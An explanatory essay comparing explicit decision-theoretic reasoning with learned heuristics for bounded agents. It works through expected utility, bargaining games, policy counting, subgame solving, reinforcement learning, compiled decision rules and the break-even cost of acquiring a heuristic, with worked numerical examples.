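# Explicit decision theory or learned heuristics: what each costs a bounded agent, and what heuristics cost in negotiation

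## What are the two ways of deciding, and what makes an agent bounded?

An agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, can decide by analysis or by rule. Decision theory describes the analysis, which is called explicit decision-theoretic reasoning. The agent lists its options, works out what each could lead to, gives every outcome a probability and a value, and takes the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. A heuristic is a low-effort decision rule that ignores some of the available information, such as "buy the brand you bought last time". A learned heuristic is one that the agent keeps because it worked before.

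Analysis uses up time, memory and computing power. A bounded agent has only limited amounts of these, so unlike an agent with unlimited resources, it has to consider whether a decision is worth analyzing at all.

### Expected utility, trees and policies

A utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If an option P leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

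V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. For someone who values every euro equally, its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero. Utility need not be proportional to money. A person who would miss the rent after losing €10 might give that loss a utility of −30, and for that person the original gamble has an expected utility of −5.

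In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an axiomatic argument for using this average rather than some other summary. Suppose an agent ranks all gambles consistently, regards no outcome as infinitely better than another, and keeps its preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Its choices then match those of an agent that maximizes expected utility.

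A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, with a payoff at the end of each path. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a medical case small enough to draw as one. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure or only in mild distress, and someone must decide whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Ventilating her needlessly can mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia, but if she is in respiratory failure, going without a ventilator carries a high risk of cardiac arrest. The tree branches first on the decision and then on her true condition, giving four paths, each with a utility as its payoff.

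To see how the tree yields a decision, suppose, with invented numbers, that treating a patient in failure has a utility of 70 and treating one who is not has a utility of 60, while leaving them untreated has utilities of 10 and 100 respectively. If p is the probability of failure, the expected utility is 60 + 10p for the ventilator and 100 − 90p for waiting. These are equal at p = 0.4, so the ventilator is the better choice when p is above 0.4.

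Real problems often involve several choices in a row. Backward induction solves a decision tree of such choices by working from the last ones back to the first. If the physician could order a blood test before deciding, she would first settle what to do after each possible result, then decide whether the test was worth ordering. Her answer would be a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation the agent might meet, such as "order the test, ventilate if it is positive, otherwise wait". A policy can also be a heuristic adopted without calculation, such as "ventilate every patient who struggles to breathe".

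### Simon and the option that is good enough

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, objected to economic man, the agent at the centre of economists' models, who knows all his options, foresees their consequences and solves whatever optimization problem results. Simon wanted to replace him with an agent with "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". One of his arguments was that exact analysis of chess would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and he saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier.

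His best-known alternative is satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A driver who has decided to accept any parking space within 200 metres of the theatre takes the first one he finds and never learns whether a nearer one was free. He doesn't need to estimate probabilities or compare spaces, but he does need a sensible aspiration level. If his limit is 20 metres, he may still be circling when the play begins, and if it is two kilometres, he may have a long walk. The economist Reinhard Selten later built a model in which agents have an aspiration level for each of several goals and raise or lower each level depending on what proves feasible.

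Economists took up Simon's idea in a form he had not intended. Following George Stigler's 1961 work, many treated bounded rationality as ordinary maximization with the cost of searching and deciding added as a constraint. Milton Friedman's methodology made this easier to accept, since on his view a model may describe people as if they solved an equation that nobody believes they solve. Simon was asking about the procedure itself: how an agent searches, when it stops, and how it combines what it has found.

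Explicit reasoning and heuristics differ in procedure, but either can produce the same act. A driver who has computed the ideal cut-off distance and a driver who has always used 200 metres may park in the same space. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which act an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires, but not how the agent should arrive at it. An agent that chooses the best option by habit therefore satisfies the principle in full.

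### Good's two types of rationality

An exercise in the same text considers an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down and compute the expected utility of each turn before taking the better one. If computing takes any time or effort, the third option is generally worse than one of the other two, because the agent will end up turning left or right anyway and will have spent that time or effort as well. But an agent that has not yet done the computation may have no idea which turn is the better one.

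The statistician L. J. Savage gave a sharper example of the difficulty in 1967. A person who must bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. This is because the theory assumes that agents already know everything that follows logically from what they know (philosophers call this logical omniscience), and the digit follows from the definition of π. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

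I. J. Good, another statistician, had been working on the problem since a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, which became the paper *Rational Decisions*. The rules of rational behaviour, he observed, take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in keeping that expense down. From Good comes a pair of terms that Horvitz and colleagues set side by side. Type I rationality is reasoning that conforms to the axioms of decision theory whatever the reasoning costs. Type II rationality takes the cost into account. Good (1971), in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, defined Type II as the recommendation "to maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing". (Horvitz and colleagues date the distinction to 1952; Good himself, in 1971, cited an article of his from 1962.)

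Good kept expected utility as the standard but included the losses from deliberation in the calculation. In the ventilator case, a Type I computer assistant would work through its whole network of medical probabilities before making a recommendation, while the patient gasped for breath. A Type II assistant would take into account that treatment loses value with every minute she spends in respiratory failure, and might recommend the ventilator on a rough estimate.

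Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give an example in which an agent is shown a number and asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, but the agent may also say "pass" and collect $1. Suppose the number is as likely to be prime as not, and the agent has no computer. A blind guess is worth nothing on average, passing is worth $1, and a certain answer is worth $1,000 before subtracting the value of the agent's labour. Type I rationality requires the full calculation in every case. A Type II agent should calculate rather than pass if it values the hours of work required at $300, but it should pass if it values them at $1,200. It could also try a few small divisors, answer "not prime" if one of them divides the number, and pass if none does.

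Halpern and colleagues model such an agent as choosing among whole programs while it is uncertain how long each will run and how often each will be right. If it could choose after seeing the number, the best program would simply print the right answer and stop, but the agent does not know which program that is. Its uncertainty must also cover mathematically impossible cases, such as a composite number turning out to be prime, because a bounded agent can be unsure of things that are logically settled. Its choice is close to a policy, since a program fixes a response to every number it might meet.

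In this model, computation reduces the agent's payoff. Halpern and colleagues also review a tradition in which the agent can compute without penalty up to a fixed limit, but not beyond it. The agent there is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and therefore fixed memory. If the stakes rise from ten dollars to a million, the first kind of agent will think longer, but the second kind cannot if it is already at its limit.

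### A bargaining game with a shrinking pie

In all these cases, nobody is planning against the agent. In a negotiation the other party is choosing too, so we need two more terms. A negotiator's fallback is what she gets if no agreement is reached. Her reservation value is the worst deal she should still accept, given that fallback. If a woman selling her car has a firm offer of $4,000 from a dealer, her fallback is $4,000 and, if she cares only about money, so is her reservation value. If there is instead an even chance that the dealer will lower his offer to $3,000, her reservation value drops to the expected offer, $3,500.

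In the smallest bargaining game, one player makes a single offer to divide a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Washington State University's lecture slides *Bargaining Games* (2017) solve the game backward, starting with the responder's choice. Since she gets nothing by refusing, she accepts any share of zero or more, so the proposer can keep the whole sum.

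Camerer and Johnson (1993), in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, used a longer game with counteroffers. Two players divide $5.00, and the first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, the amount shrinks to $2.50 and she proposes a division. If the first player refuses that, the amount shrinks to $1.25 and he makes a last offer. If the second player refuses that, both get nothing.

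If each player cares only about money, accepts when indifferent, and expects the other to reason in the same way, we can solve the game by backward induction, starting in the third round. There the second player would get nothing by refusing, so the first player offers her nothing and keeps $1.25. In the second round, the first player can count on $1.25 if he refuses, so the second player must offer him $1.25 of the $2.50 and keeps the other $1.25. In the first round, then, the second player can count on $1.25 if she refuses, so the first player offers her $1.25 and keeps $3.75.

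| Round | Pie | Who proposes | Responder's reservation value | Offer | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.25 | First player | $0 | $0 | $1.25 |
| 2 | $2.50 | Second player | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 1 | $5.00 | First player | $1.25 | $1.25 | $3.75 |

In this solution the second player accepts at once, so play never reaches the two smaller pies, but they still determine the split. Both players have a fallback of zero, which is what they get if they never agree. However, the second player's reservation value in the first round is $1.25, because refusing leads to another round rather than ending the game. The assumption that indifferent players accept has little effect on the split. If the players, dealing in whole cents, insisted on strictly more than they could get by refusing, the first player would have to offer $1.26 and would keep $3.74.

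Game theorists call this solution the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing their plan while the other keeps theirs, at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

A first player who doesn't want to work through all this can use the heuristic "offer half". He offers $2.50, a second player with a reservation value of $1.25 accepts, and the first player keeps the other $2.50. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) used these two offers, $1.25 and $2.50, as benchmarks for their experiments in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*.

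"Offer half" uses only the size of the first pie. It leaves out how fast the pie shrinks, who proposes next and how many rounds remain, and the calculated answer depends heavily on the number of rounds. If the game ended after one round, backward induction would give the first player all $5.00. If it ended after two, the second player could hold out for the whole $2.50 in the last round, so the first player would have to offer her $2.50 at the start, the same amount as under the heuristic.

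## What does it cost to analyse a decision tree in full?

Suppose the players in the shrinking-pie game make their offers in whole cents. The first player can offer anything from nothing to $5.00, so he has 501 possible offers. If the second player refuses, she has 251 possible ways to split the remaining $2.50, and if he refuses, he has 126 for the last $1.25. A tree of the whole game therefore contains 501 × 251 × 126 = 15,844,626 sequences of three offers.

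Backward induction takes far less work than that. The rest of the game is the same whichever offer the responder refuses, because the pie shrinks to the same size and the old offer no longer counts. Although 125,751 pairs of offers lead to the third round, a player can solve that round once for all of them by examining 126 offers. The second round takes another 251 and the first another 501, for a total of 878. An extra round multiplies the number of sequences but only adds to the number of offers to examine. Ten rounds with 100 possible offers in each would give 10²⁰ sequences but only 1,000 offers to examine.

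### Offers that reveal something

This saving disappears when an offer reveals something about the person who made it. Suppose the second player doesn't know whether the first can wait for the third round. An opening offer of $2.40 suggests that he can't, and one of $0.50 suggests that he can, so her best counteroffer depends on which offer she refused. She may need to solve the second round separately for each of the 501 opening offers, and the players may need to solve the third separately for each of the 125,751 pairs of offers.

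In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, two negotiators with private deadlines divide a sum, and either can make an offer at any moment. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the party who faces it concedes everything. Anyone who makes an offer before then shows that his deadline is probably early, so the other party does better to refuse and wait. Offers reveal much less in some equilibria of *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), where the proposer chooses from the same offers in two successive rounds and only the most generous one shows that the deadline is near.

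To solve such games, an analyst has to find strategies and beliefs together. Each party's strategy must be the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs must fit the offers it has received. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) uses this pair of conditions, called sequential equilibrium, and still works backward from the last period. According to An, Gatti and Lesser (2012), in *Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices*, the literature covers only very narrow kinds of uncertainty, and researchers developed heuristics because no algorithm was generally applicable. Uncertainty about a single party's deadline is one case that takes little computation to solve. The algorithm in Gatti (2008), *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertain Deadlines*, works backward from the last possible deadline. With linear utilities, its running time grows in proportion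 to the number of issues times the length of the bargaining.

Hidden information can also make it impossible to solve the end of a game separately from the rest. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a coin toss that only one player sees. He can sell the coin, for an average gain of $0.50 if it landed heads or an average loss of $0.50 if it landed tails, or he can play on. If he plays on, his opponent guesses how the coin landed, and she wins $1 from him if she is right and pays him $1 if she is wrong.

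She should guess heads 25% of the time. If he plays on, he then gains $0.50 on average with heads and loses $0.50 on average with tails. Selling would bring him the same amounts, so he can do no better than break even overall. If the two selling prices were swapped, she should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing stage would be unchanged. The only difference is in an option he has already passed up, which an analysis starting with her guess would leave out.

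### Paths and policies

A decision tree can have far more policies than paths, because a path is one way events can unfold, while a policy specifies an action for every situation that might arise. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, choosing from three actions each time, and makes one of two possible observations between decisions. There are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 108 paths. A policy specifies an action for the start, for each of the two first observations and for each of the four pairs of observations, which makes seven decision points and 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. With ten decisions there are about 30 million paths, 1,023 decision points and 3¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 489 digits.

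Kaelbling et al. (1998) build policies recursively for agents that cannot observe the state directly. A policy consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, a shorter policy to follow afterwards. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step policies, 3 × 3² = 27 two-step policies and 3 × 27² = 2,187 three-step policies. The number of decision points in a policy grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of decision points, which makes the growth in policies double-exponential.

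An agent can normally find the best policy by working backward through the tree, without comparing policies one by one. The tree for three decisions has 43 choice points (1 + 6 + 36), because it separates histories that differ in their actions as well as those that differ in their observations. The agent compares three actions at each point, so it needs 129 evaluations to find the best of the 2,187 policies. This method relies on the environment responding only to what the agent actually does.

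A predictor can respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose a negotiator can reliably predict how her counterpart would answer any offer. If he would refuse both $1.00 and $0.50, she offers him $2.50, which he accepts. Otherwise she tosses a coin to decide which of the two smaller sums to offer. If he would accept both, he gets $0.75 on average. Refusing only the $0.50 lowers his average to $0.50, and refusing only the $1.00 lowers it to $0.25. A policy of refusing both gets him $2.50, but he can't find it by improving one answer at a time and has to compare combinations of answers.

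With two offers there are only four combinations, but in general the agent can't rule out any policy without checking it, because for every policy there is a possible predictor that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy in every situation and punishes any departure from it. In updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents that face predictors, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in advance and then follows it. Without further assumptions, the agent must check all 3¹⁰²³ policies in the ten-decision example.

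Even writing such a problem down takes many numbers, because the description must give the chance of the next observation for every policy at every decision point. Counting the final outcome as an observation too, three decisions require 2,187 × 7 = 15,309 probabilities. The description is shorter if the environment is locally affine, which means that each of these chances is a sum of separate effects from the agent's choices at different decision points, added to a baseline. Each chance then needs one number for the baseline and, for each of the seven decision points, two numbers for the effect of switching from a default action to one of the other two. That is 15 numbers for each chance and 105 altogether. For ten decisions the total is about 2.1 million, instead of 1,023 × 3¹⁰²³. The size of the description therefore grows exponentially with the number of decisions rather than double-exponentially.

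This assumption fails for the negotiator with the coin, because the effect of refusing $1.00 depends on whether her counterpart would also refuse $0.50. An analyst can still approximate such a problem by measuring the effects of small changes to a default policy. But if the default is to accept both sums, the approximation misses the $2.50, because only changing both responses together produces it.

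The best policy can be hard to find even when the assumption holds. Suppose a negotiator can take a safe deal worth 0.5 or bluff, which is worth 1 if the other party is unprepared and 0 otherwise. She can predict the probability p that he bluffs, and she is prepared with the same probability. Both probabilities are linear in p, but his expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5p − p², which peaks at p = ¼. The value of bluffing a little more therefore depends on how likely he already is to bluff. In a larger problem, an agent that improves its policy in small steps may stop at one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

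### Beliefs about beliefs

Real negotiators rarely predict each other this well. They guess about each other, including about what the other side believes about them. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz, in *Resource Bounded Decision-Theoretic Bargaining with Finite Interactive Epistemologies* (2011), worked out how much computation this takes in a game where a seller names falling prices until a buyer accepts. Only the buyer knows what the item is worth to her, and delay reduces both parties' profits. A level-0 seller lowers the price by a fixed or random amount, and a level-0 buyer accepts any price that leaves her a set minimum profit. A level-1 agent calculates its best choice against level-0 opponents. A level-2 agent also allows for level-1 opponents, so it must reason about what they believe about agents in its role.

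In one example, a level-1 buyer values the item at 0.9, and each round of waiting reduces a profit to 70% of its value. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the seller is following a price list that begins 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, and a 30% chance that he is cutting the price by 0.2 each time. When he asks 0.8, both guesses fit, and she expects the next price to be 0.67 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.67) = 0.161 and buying now is worth 0.1, so she refuses. His next price, 0.6, is not on the list, which leaves only the second guess. She waits once more and buys at 0.4.

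Both of the buyer's guesses were wrong. The seller had a different list, and his next price, 0.3, would have contradicted her remaining guess. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz recommend that the buyer always give some probability to a seller who names prices at random, since no price can rule out such a seller.

The buyer's work grows only linearly with the number of guesses she keeps. The seller must choose a whole schedule of falling prices, and any set of possible prices forms a schedule when put in descending order, so 46 possible prices give 2⁴⁶ schedules, about 70 trillion. He could instead work backward from every belief he might come to hold about the buyer, but for a level-2 seller the number of such beliefs grows double-exponentially.

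Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz reduced the work by memoization, which means storing each result and reusing it when the same problem recurs. Their program stored the best continuation for each state of the seller's beliefs. Many schedules lead to the same beliefs, so different histories can share a single solution, as in the shrinking-pie game. For example, if a buyer accepts any price up to some limit, a seller who knows she refused 0.48 learns nothing more from her earlier refusal of 0.60. The results below are for a level-2 seller with no deadline who considers three kinds of buyer.

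| Step between prices | Possible calculations | Calculations made | Seconds | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.180 |
| 0.10 | 1,024 | 30 | 3.1 | 0.202 |
| 0.05 | 524,288 | 66 | 6.5 | 0.205 |
| 0.02 | 70,368,744,177,664 | 174 | 17.9 | 0.216 |

Limiting the negotiation to seven offers raised the number of calculations at the finest step from 174 to 610, because the same beliefs need a separate solution for each number of rounds left. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz had no theory of how much memoization saves in general, so a seller could not count on similar savings in advance.

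### Options, probabilities and utilities

So far we have taken the tree as given, but in practice someone has to draw it, beginning with the options. The woman selling her car in the previous section could vary the price, but she could also include winter tyres, delay the handover or promise to pay for repairs in the first month. These three extras, each of which she can include or leave out, multiply her possible offers by eight. If she doesn't think of them, she won't find them by analysing her original tree, however thoroughly she does it.

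The number of probabilities can also become unmanageable. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, by Boutilier and Poole, describes a robot that fetches coffee. Five true-or-false facts matter: whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, whether it is wet, whether the user wants coffee and whether the user has it. These give 32 states, so a table of the probabilities of moving between states has 1,024 entries for every action. With ten more facts it would have over a billion. Boutilier and Poole record only the dependencies that matter. For instance, whether the robot is wet after its trip depends only on the rain, the umbrella and whether it was wet before.

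Someone also has to supply the numbers. For *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (1988), Kalagnanam and Henrion asked experienced motorcycle mechanics how likely each possible fault was, given a symptom, and how long each part took to check. The mechanics' time estimates differed by up to a factor of three, though they agreed on which checks took longer. Their probabilities differed so much that they ranked the faults in different orders. Kalagnanam and Henrion thought this was probably because mechanics at dealerships saw newer motorcycles than mechanics in garages did. If so, a mechanic who moved between the two would need new probabilities.

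Once the numbers were known, the calculation was short. An engine that starts but runs irregularly has six possible causes in their list, so there are 720 orders in which to check them. The mechanic can find the best order without comparing all 720, by dividing the cost c of checking each part by the probability p that it is faulty, then checking the parts from lowest ratio to highest. To see why, take two parts, j and k, that are next to each other in the order. Checking j first wastes cⱼ if k is faulty and saves cₖ if j is. Checking j first therefore costs less on average when cⱼpₖ is less than cₖpⱼ, that is, when j has the lower ratio. The rule assumes that exactly one part is faulty, that every check is conclusive and that the cost of a check doesn't depend on which checks came before it.

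Medical diagnosis rarely allows such a shortcut. As Kalagnanam and Henrion explain, a full analysis needs a prior probability for each disease, a cost for each test, a measure of how informative each test is, and a cost to the patient for every combination of treatment and disease. Ten treatments and twenty diseases make 200 combinations. The value of two tests together is not the sum of their individual values, so the analyst generally has to evaluate each testing strategy separately.

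### Pruning, shortcuts and stopping early

Some methods reduce the work without changing the answer. Kaelbling et al. discard a policy if, for every belief the agent might have about the state of the world, some other policy does at least as well. If only 5 of the 27 two-step policies remain, there are 3 × 5² = 75 three-step candidates instead of 2,187. But with ten possible observations instead of two, those five policies would produce 3 × 5¹⁰, or about 29 million, candidates.

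An agent can also limit how far ahead it looks, though its answer may be worse. Suppose the first player in the shrinking-pie game faces an opponent who calculates fully. If he looks at only one round, he offers nothing, she refuses, and he gets $1.25 in the second round. If he looks two rounds ahead and assumes the second is the last, he offers $2.50 and keeps $2.50. If he looks at all three rounds, he keeps $3.75. Johnson and colleagues tracked which amounts players looked up during this game, and the pattern fitted limited lookahead rather than backward induction. In medicine, a diagnostic program from 1968 evaluated one test at a time instead of whole strategies, and Kalagnanam and Henrion report that its designers found this a good heuristic.

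An agent can estimate the value of positions beyond the limit, perhaps using an estimate learned from experience. This is harder in games with hidden information. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that the value of a position in these games depends on how likely the player thinks each possible state is, which depends on the other players' strategies. One fixed estimate for each position is therefore not enough.

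Programmers often solve a smaller version of a very large game first. Brown and Sandholm put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10¹⁶¹ decision points, against 10¹³ for the limit version, which researchers had essentially solved in full. A program can solve a simplified no-limit game with fewer bet sizes, use the solution as a rough plan, and then recalculate in finer detail the part of the game it reaches during play. These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em.

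Recalculation can make the plan worse if the program assumes that its opponent has followed the plan so far. In the coin game, suppose the plan has the first player playing on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Under this plan, the coin is heads 60% of the time when he plays on, so the program recalculates and always guesses heads. The first player can now sell with heads and play on with tails, which brings him $0.75 on average, when correct play by the program would hold him to zero. A safer calculation lets him leave this part of the game and collect what he could have won against the original plan. The program's new strategy is then no easier to exploit than the old one. Researchers call such modified games gadget games, which are still part of the standard method in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026).

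Sampling replaces a complete comparison with a partial one. If an agent draws 45 options at random and takes the best of them, it has a 90% chance of getting one from the top 5%, however many options there are. It must still be able to tell how good each option is, which in a tree depends on later choices. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, give every point in the tree its own resource parameter β, which can be read as the number of samples the agent draws there. If the options x have utilities U(x) and default probabilities Q(x), the value of the point is

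V = (1/β) log Σ Q(x)e^(βU(x)).

With two equally likely options worth 0 and 10, V is close to 5 when β is near zero, 6.2 when β is 0.1 and 9.3 when β is 1, and it approaches 10 as β grows. By varying β, an agent can spend more effort on some decisions than on others. Negative values of β describe an opponent who tries to minimize the agent's utility. For the same two options, V is 3.8 when β is −0.1, and as β goes to negative infinity it approaches 0, the result against an opponent who never makes a mistake.

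Once an anytime method has completed a first rough calculation, it has a usable answer whenever the agent has to stop. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz's seller can begin with prices 0.20 apart and have a schedule in about a second. He then recalculates with smaller steps, keeping the last schedule he completed, until time runs out or further calculation is no longer worthwhile. In their results, his expected profit rose from 0.180 with the largest step to 0.216 with the smallest. The better search may account for only part of that rise, because the step size also affected what the buyer believed about the seller. With smaller steps, some of the sellers she considered possible cut their prices more slowly, so she had less reason to wait.

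## How does an agent acquire a heuristic, and when is the cost repaid?

A heuristic takes little effort to use, but an agent has to acquire it first. It can learn one from the results of its own choices, or it can analyze the problem explicitly once and store the answers as rules. Both take effort, which the agent recovers only if it uses the heuristic often enough.

### Learning from reward

A man who sells used bicycles can open each negotiation with a high price or a moderate one. He keeps an estimate of the profit from each opening, currently $40 for the high price and $50 for the moderate one. After each customer, he moves the estimate for the opening he used a quarter of the way towards the profit he made. One day he tries the high price and makes $100, so its estimate rises to 40 + 0.25 × (100 − 40) = $55. The high price now looks better, so he uses it again with the next customer.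 If she walks away, the estimate drops to $41.25 and he returns to the moderate price.

This is model-free learning. The seller has no model of how customers respond to prices, only a record of how well each opening has paid. When an action leads to another choice, the learner also counts what it expects to gain from that choice. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a widely known rule for this, Q-learning:

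Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the seller's estimate for the high price is $40 and the customer replies with a counteroffer. The seller has earned nothing yet, so r = 0, but he estimates that his best response to a counteroffer is worth $70. With α = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 40 + 0.25 × (0 + 0.9 × 70 − 40) = $45.75. He has raised his estimate for the high price to reflect a profit that may come later, without working through the rest of the tree.

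Learning this way costs him money while his estimates are wrong. With a learning rate of 0.25, he needs nine tries to remove 90% of an initial error, but a single lucky sale can change his habit. A rate of 0.05 makes him less sensitive to luck, but he then needs 45 tries. He also has to keep trying the opening that looks worse, or he might never find out if it is actually better. If he tries it with one customer in ten, and it really brings in $10 less, the experiments cost him an average of $1 per customer for as long as they continue.

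### Storing the results of an analysis

An agent that already understands the problem can avoid this trial and error. In the ventilator case from the first section, treating was better when the probability of respiratory failure exceeded 0.4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of such patients are in failure and that the physician checks two signs, a low oxygen reading and confusion. A low reading multiplies the odds of failure by 4, and a normal one halves them. Confusion doubles the odds, and its absence halves them. If the two signs are independent given the patient's condition, she can work out in advance whether to treat in each of the four possible cases.

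| Oxygen reading | Confused? | Odds of failure | Probability | Stored action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 2 to 1 | 67% | Ventilate |
| Low | No | 1 to 2 | 33% | Wait |
| Normal | Yes | 1 to 4 | 20% | Wait |
| Normal | No | 1 to 16 | 6% | Wait |

At the bedside she then needs only the rule "ventilate if the reading is low and the patient is confused", which contains no probabilities or utilities. Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, call this compilation and compare it with computing the probability afresh for each patient. They give each design a net inferential value:

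r × (expected value of a decision − cost of delay) − cost of memory.

The factor r converts the value of one decision into the value of all the decisions the system will make over its lifetime. Compiled rules respond faster, which matters most when delay is dangerous. However, each additional yes-or-no sign doubles the size of the table, so a compiled system usually has to leave some signs out and sometimes chooses worse as a result.

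Heckerman and colleagues propose choosing signs one at a time, adding whichever raises the net inferential value most and stopping when no remaining sign would raise it. This procedure can stop too early, because a pair of signs may be worth adding even if neither is alone. They also consider replacing the table with a tree, so that the agent checks a sign only when it could affect the decision. In the ventilator case, a patient with a normal reading should wait whether or not she is confused, so the tree needs three endings instead of four.

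An agent loses less by leaving signs out when the best ones are very informative. In the calculations of Heckerman and colleagues, when a few signs were very informative, an agent using a table with about 16 signs lost less than 1% of the expected value. When the evidence was weak and spread over many signs, the agent needed about 50 to keep the loss that small. A table for 16 signs has 65,536 entries, which is easy to store, but one for 50 has about 10¹⁵. These results come from assumed patterns of evidence, and Heckerman and colleagues left the study of real ones to later work.

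### The break-even rule

We can put both routes into one calculation. Let L be the cost of acquiring the heuristic, cₑ the cost of making one decision by explicit analysis, cₕ the cost of making it with the heuristic, and l the average loss from the heuristic's worse choices. Over N decisions, explicit analysis costs Ncₑ, and the heuristic costs L + N(cₕ + l). The heuristic is therefore cheaper when

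N(cₑ − cₕ − l) > L.

Suppose L is 600, cₑ is 20, cₕ is 1 and l is 4. Each use then saves 20 − 1 − 4 = 15, and 600/15 = 40, so the total savings exceed L if the agent uses the heuristic more than 40 times. If l were 19 or more, the heuristic would save nothing per use, and the savings would never exceed L, however small L was.

A rare problem may not come up 40 times. If it comes up once a year, the agent has to wait more than 40 years for the heuristic to save more than it cost, and savings in the distant future are usually worth less than savings now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, saving 15 every year forever is worth only 15/0.05 = 300 today, half of what the heuristic cost.

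A problem that arises every day can have the same effect if it keeps changing. If the heuristic becomes useless after 30 decisions and the agent has to learn a new one, it spends 600 to save 450 each time. If the heuristic lasts for 100 decisions, the agent saves 900 more than it spent. If there is a fixed chance that the problem will change after each decision, that chance must be below 1 in 40 for learning to save more than it uses on average.

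This assumes that the agent notices the change at once. Suppose the physician moves to a ward where half, rather than 20%, of the patients with trouble breathing are in failure. She should now ventilate a patient who has either sign, but her stored rule still requires both. With the utilities from the first section, l rises from zero to about 6.7 points per patient. She couldn't tell from the rule that it was out of date, because she derived it from the old 20% but didn't keep that number as part of it. A physician who calculated afresh would have to enter a figure for how common failure was, and might then notice that it had changed. The bicycle seller's estimates would adjust without his noticing the change, but only after some bad sales.

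Some learning costs are also easy to overlook. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program for 2.5 days on a rented machine with eight graphics processors. The final run cost $43.20, which excludes the experiments that led to the method. Someone who copies the method has a much smaller L than the person who developed it.

### Training against search in board games

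Researchers can measure both sides of this exchange in game-playing programs. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a search of possible continuations. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to choose which continuations to examine more closely. A developer can use computing power for training, which improves the network for every later game, or for a longer search before each move.

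In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 such programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, a program trained ten times as much played equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training. He argues that search can replace so much training because it has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

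We can use this exchange rate to apply the break-even rule to Hex. Suppose the developer has used T units of compute on training and expects to use S on search across all future games. Training ten times as much would take another 9T and save 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute if S is more than about 9.6T. The more games a program will play, the more the developer should therefore rely on training rather than search. A time limit can also matter. Neumann and Gros, who studied Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), point out that a smaller network may be preferable when time per move is short, even if a larger one would make better use of the training budget.

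Braun's chess program shows how much analysis can add to a fixed set of learned habits. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

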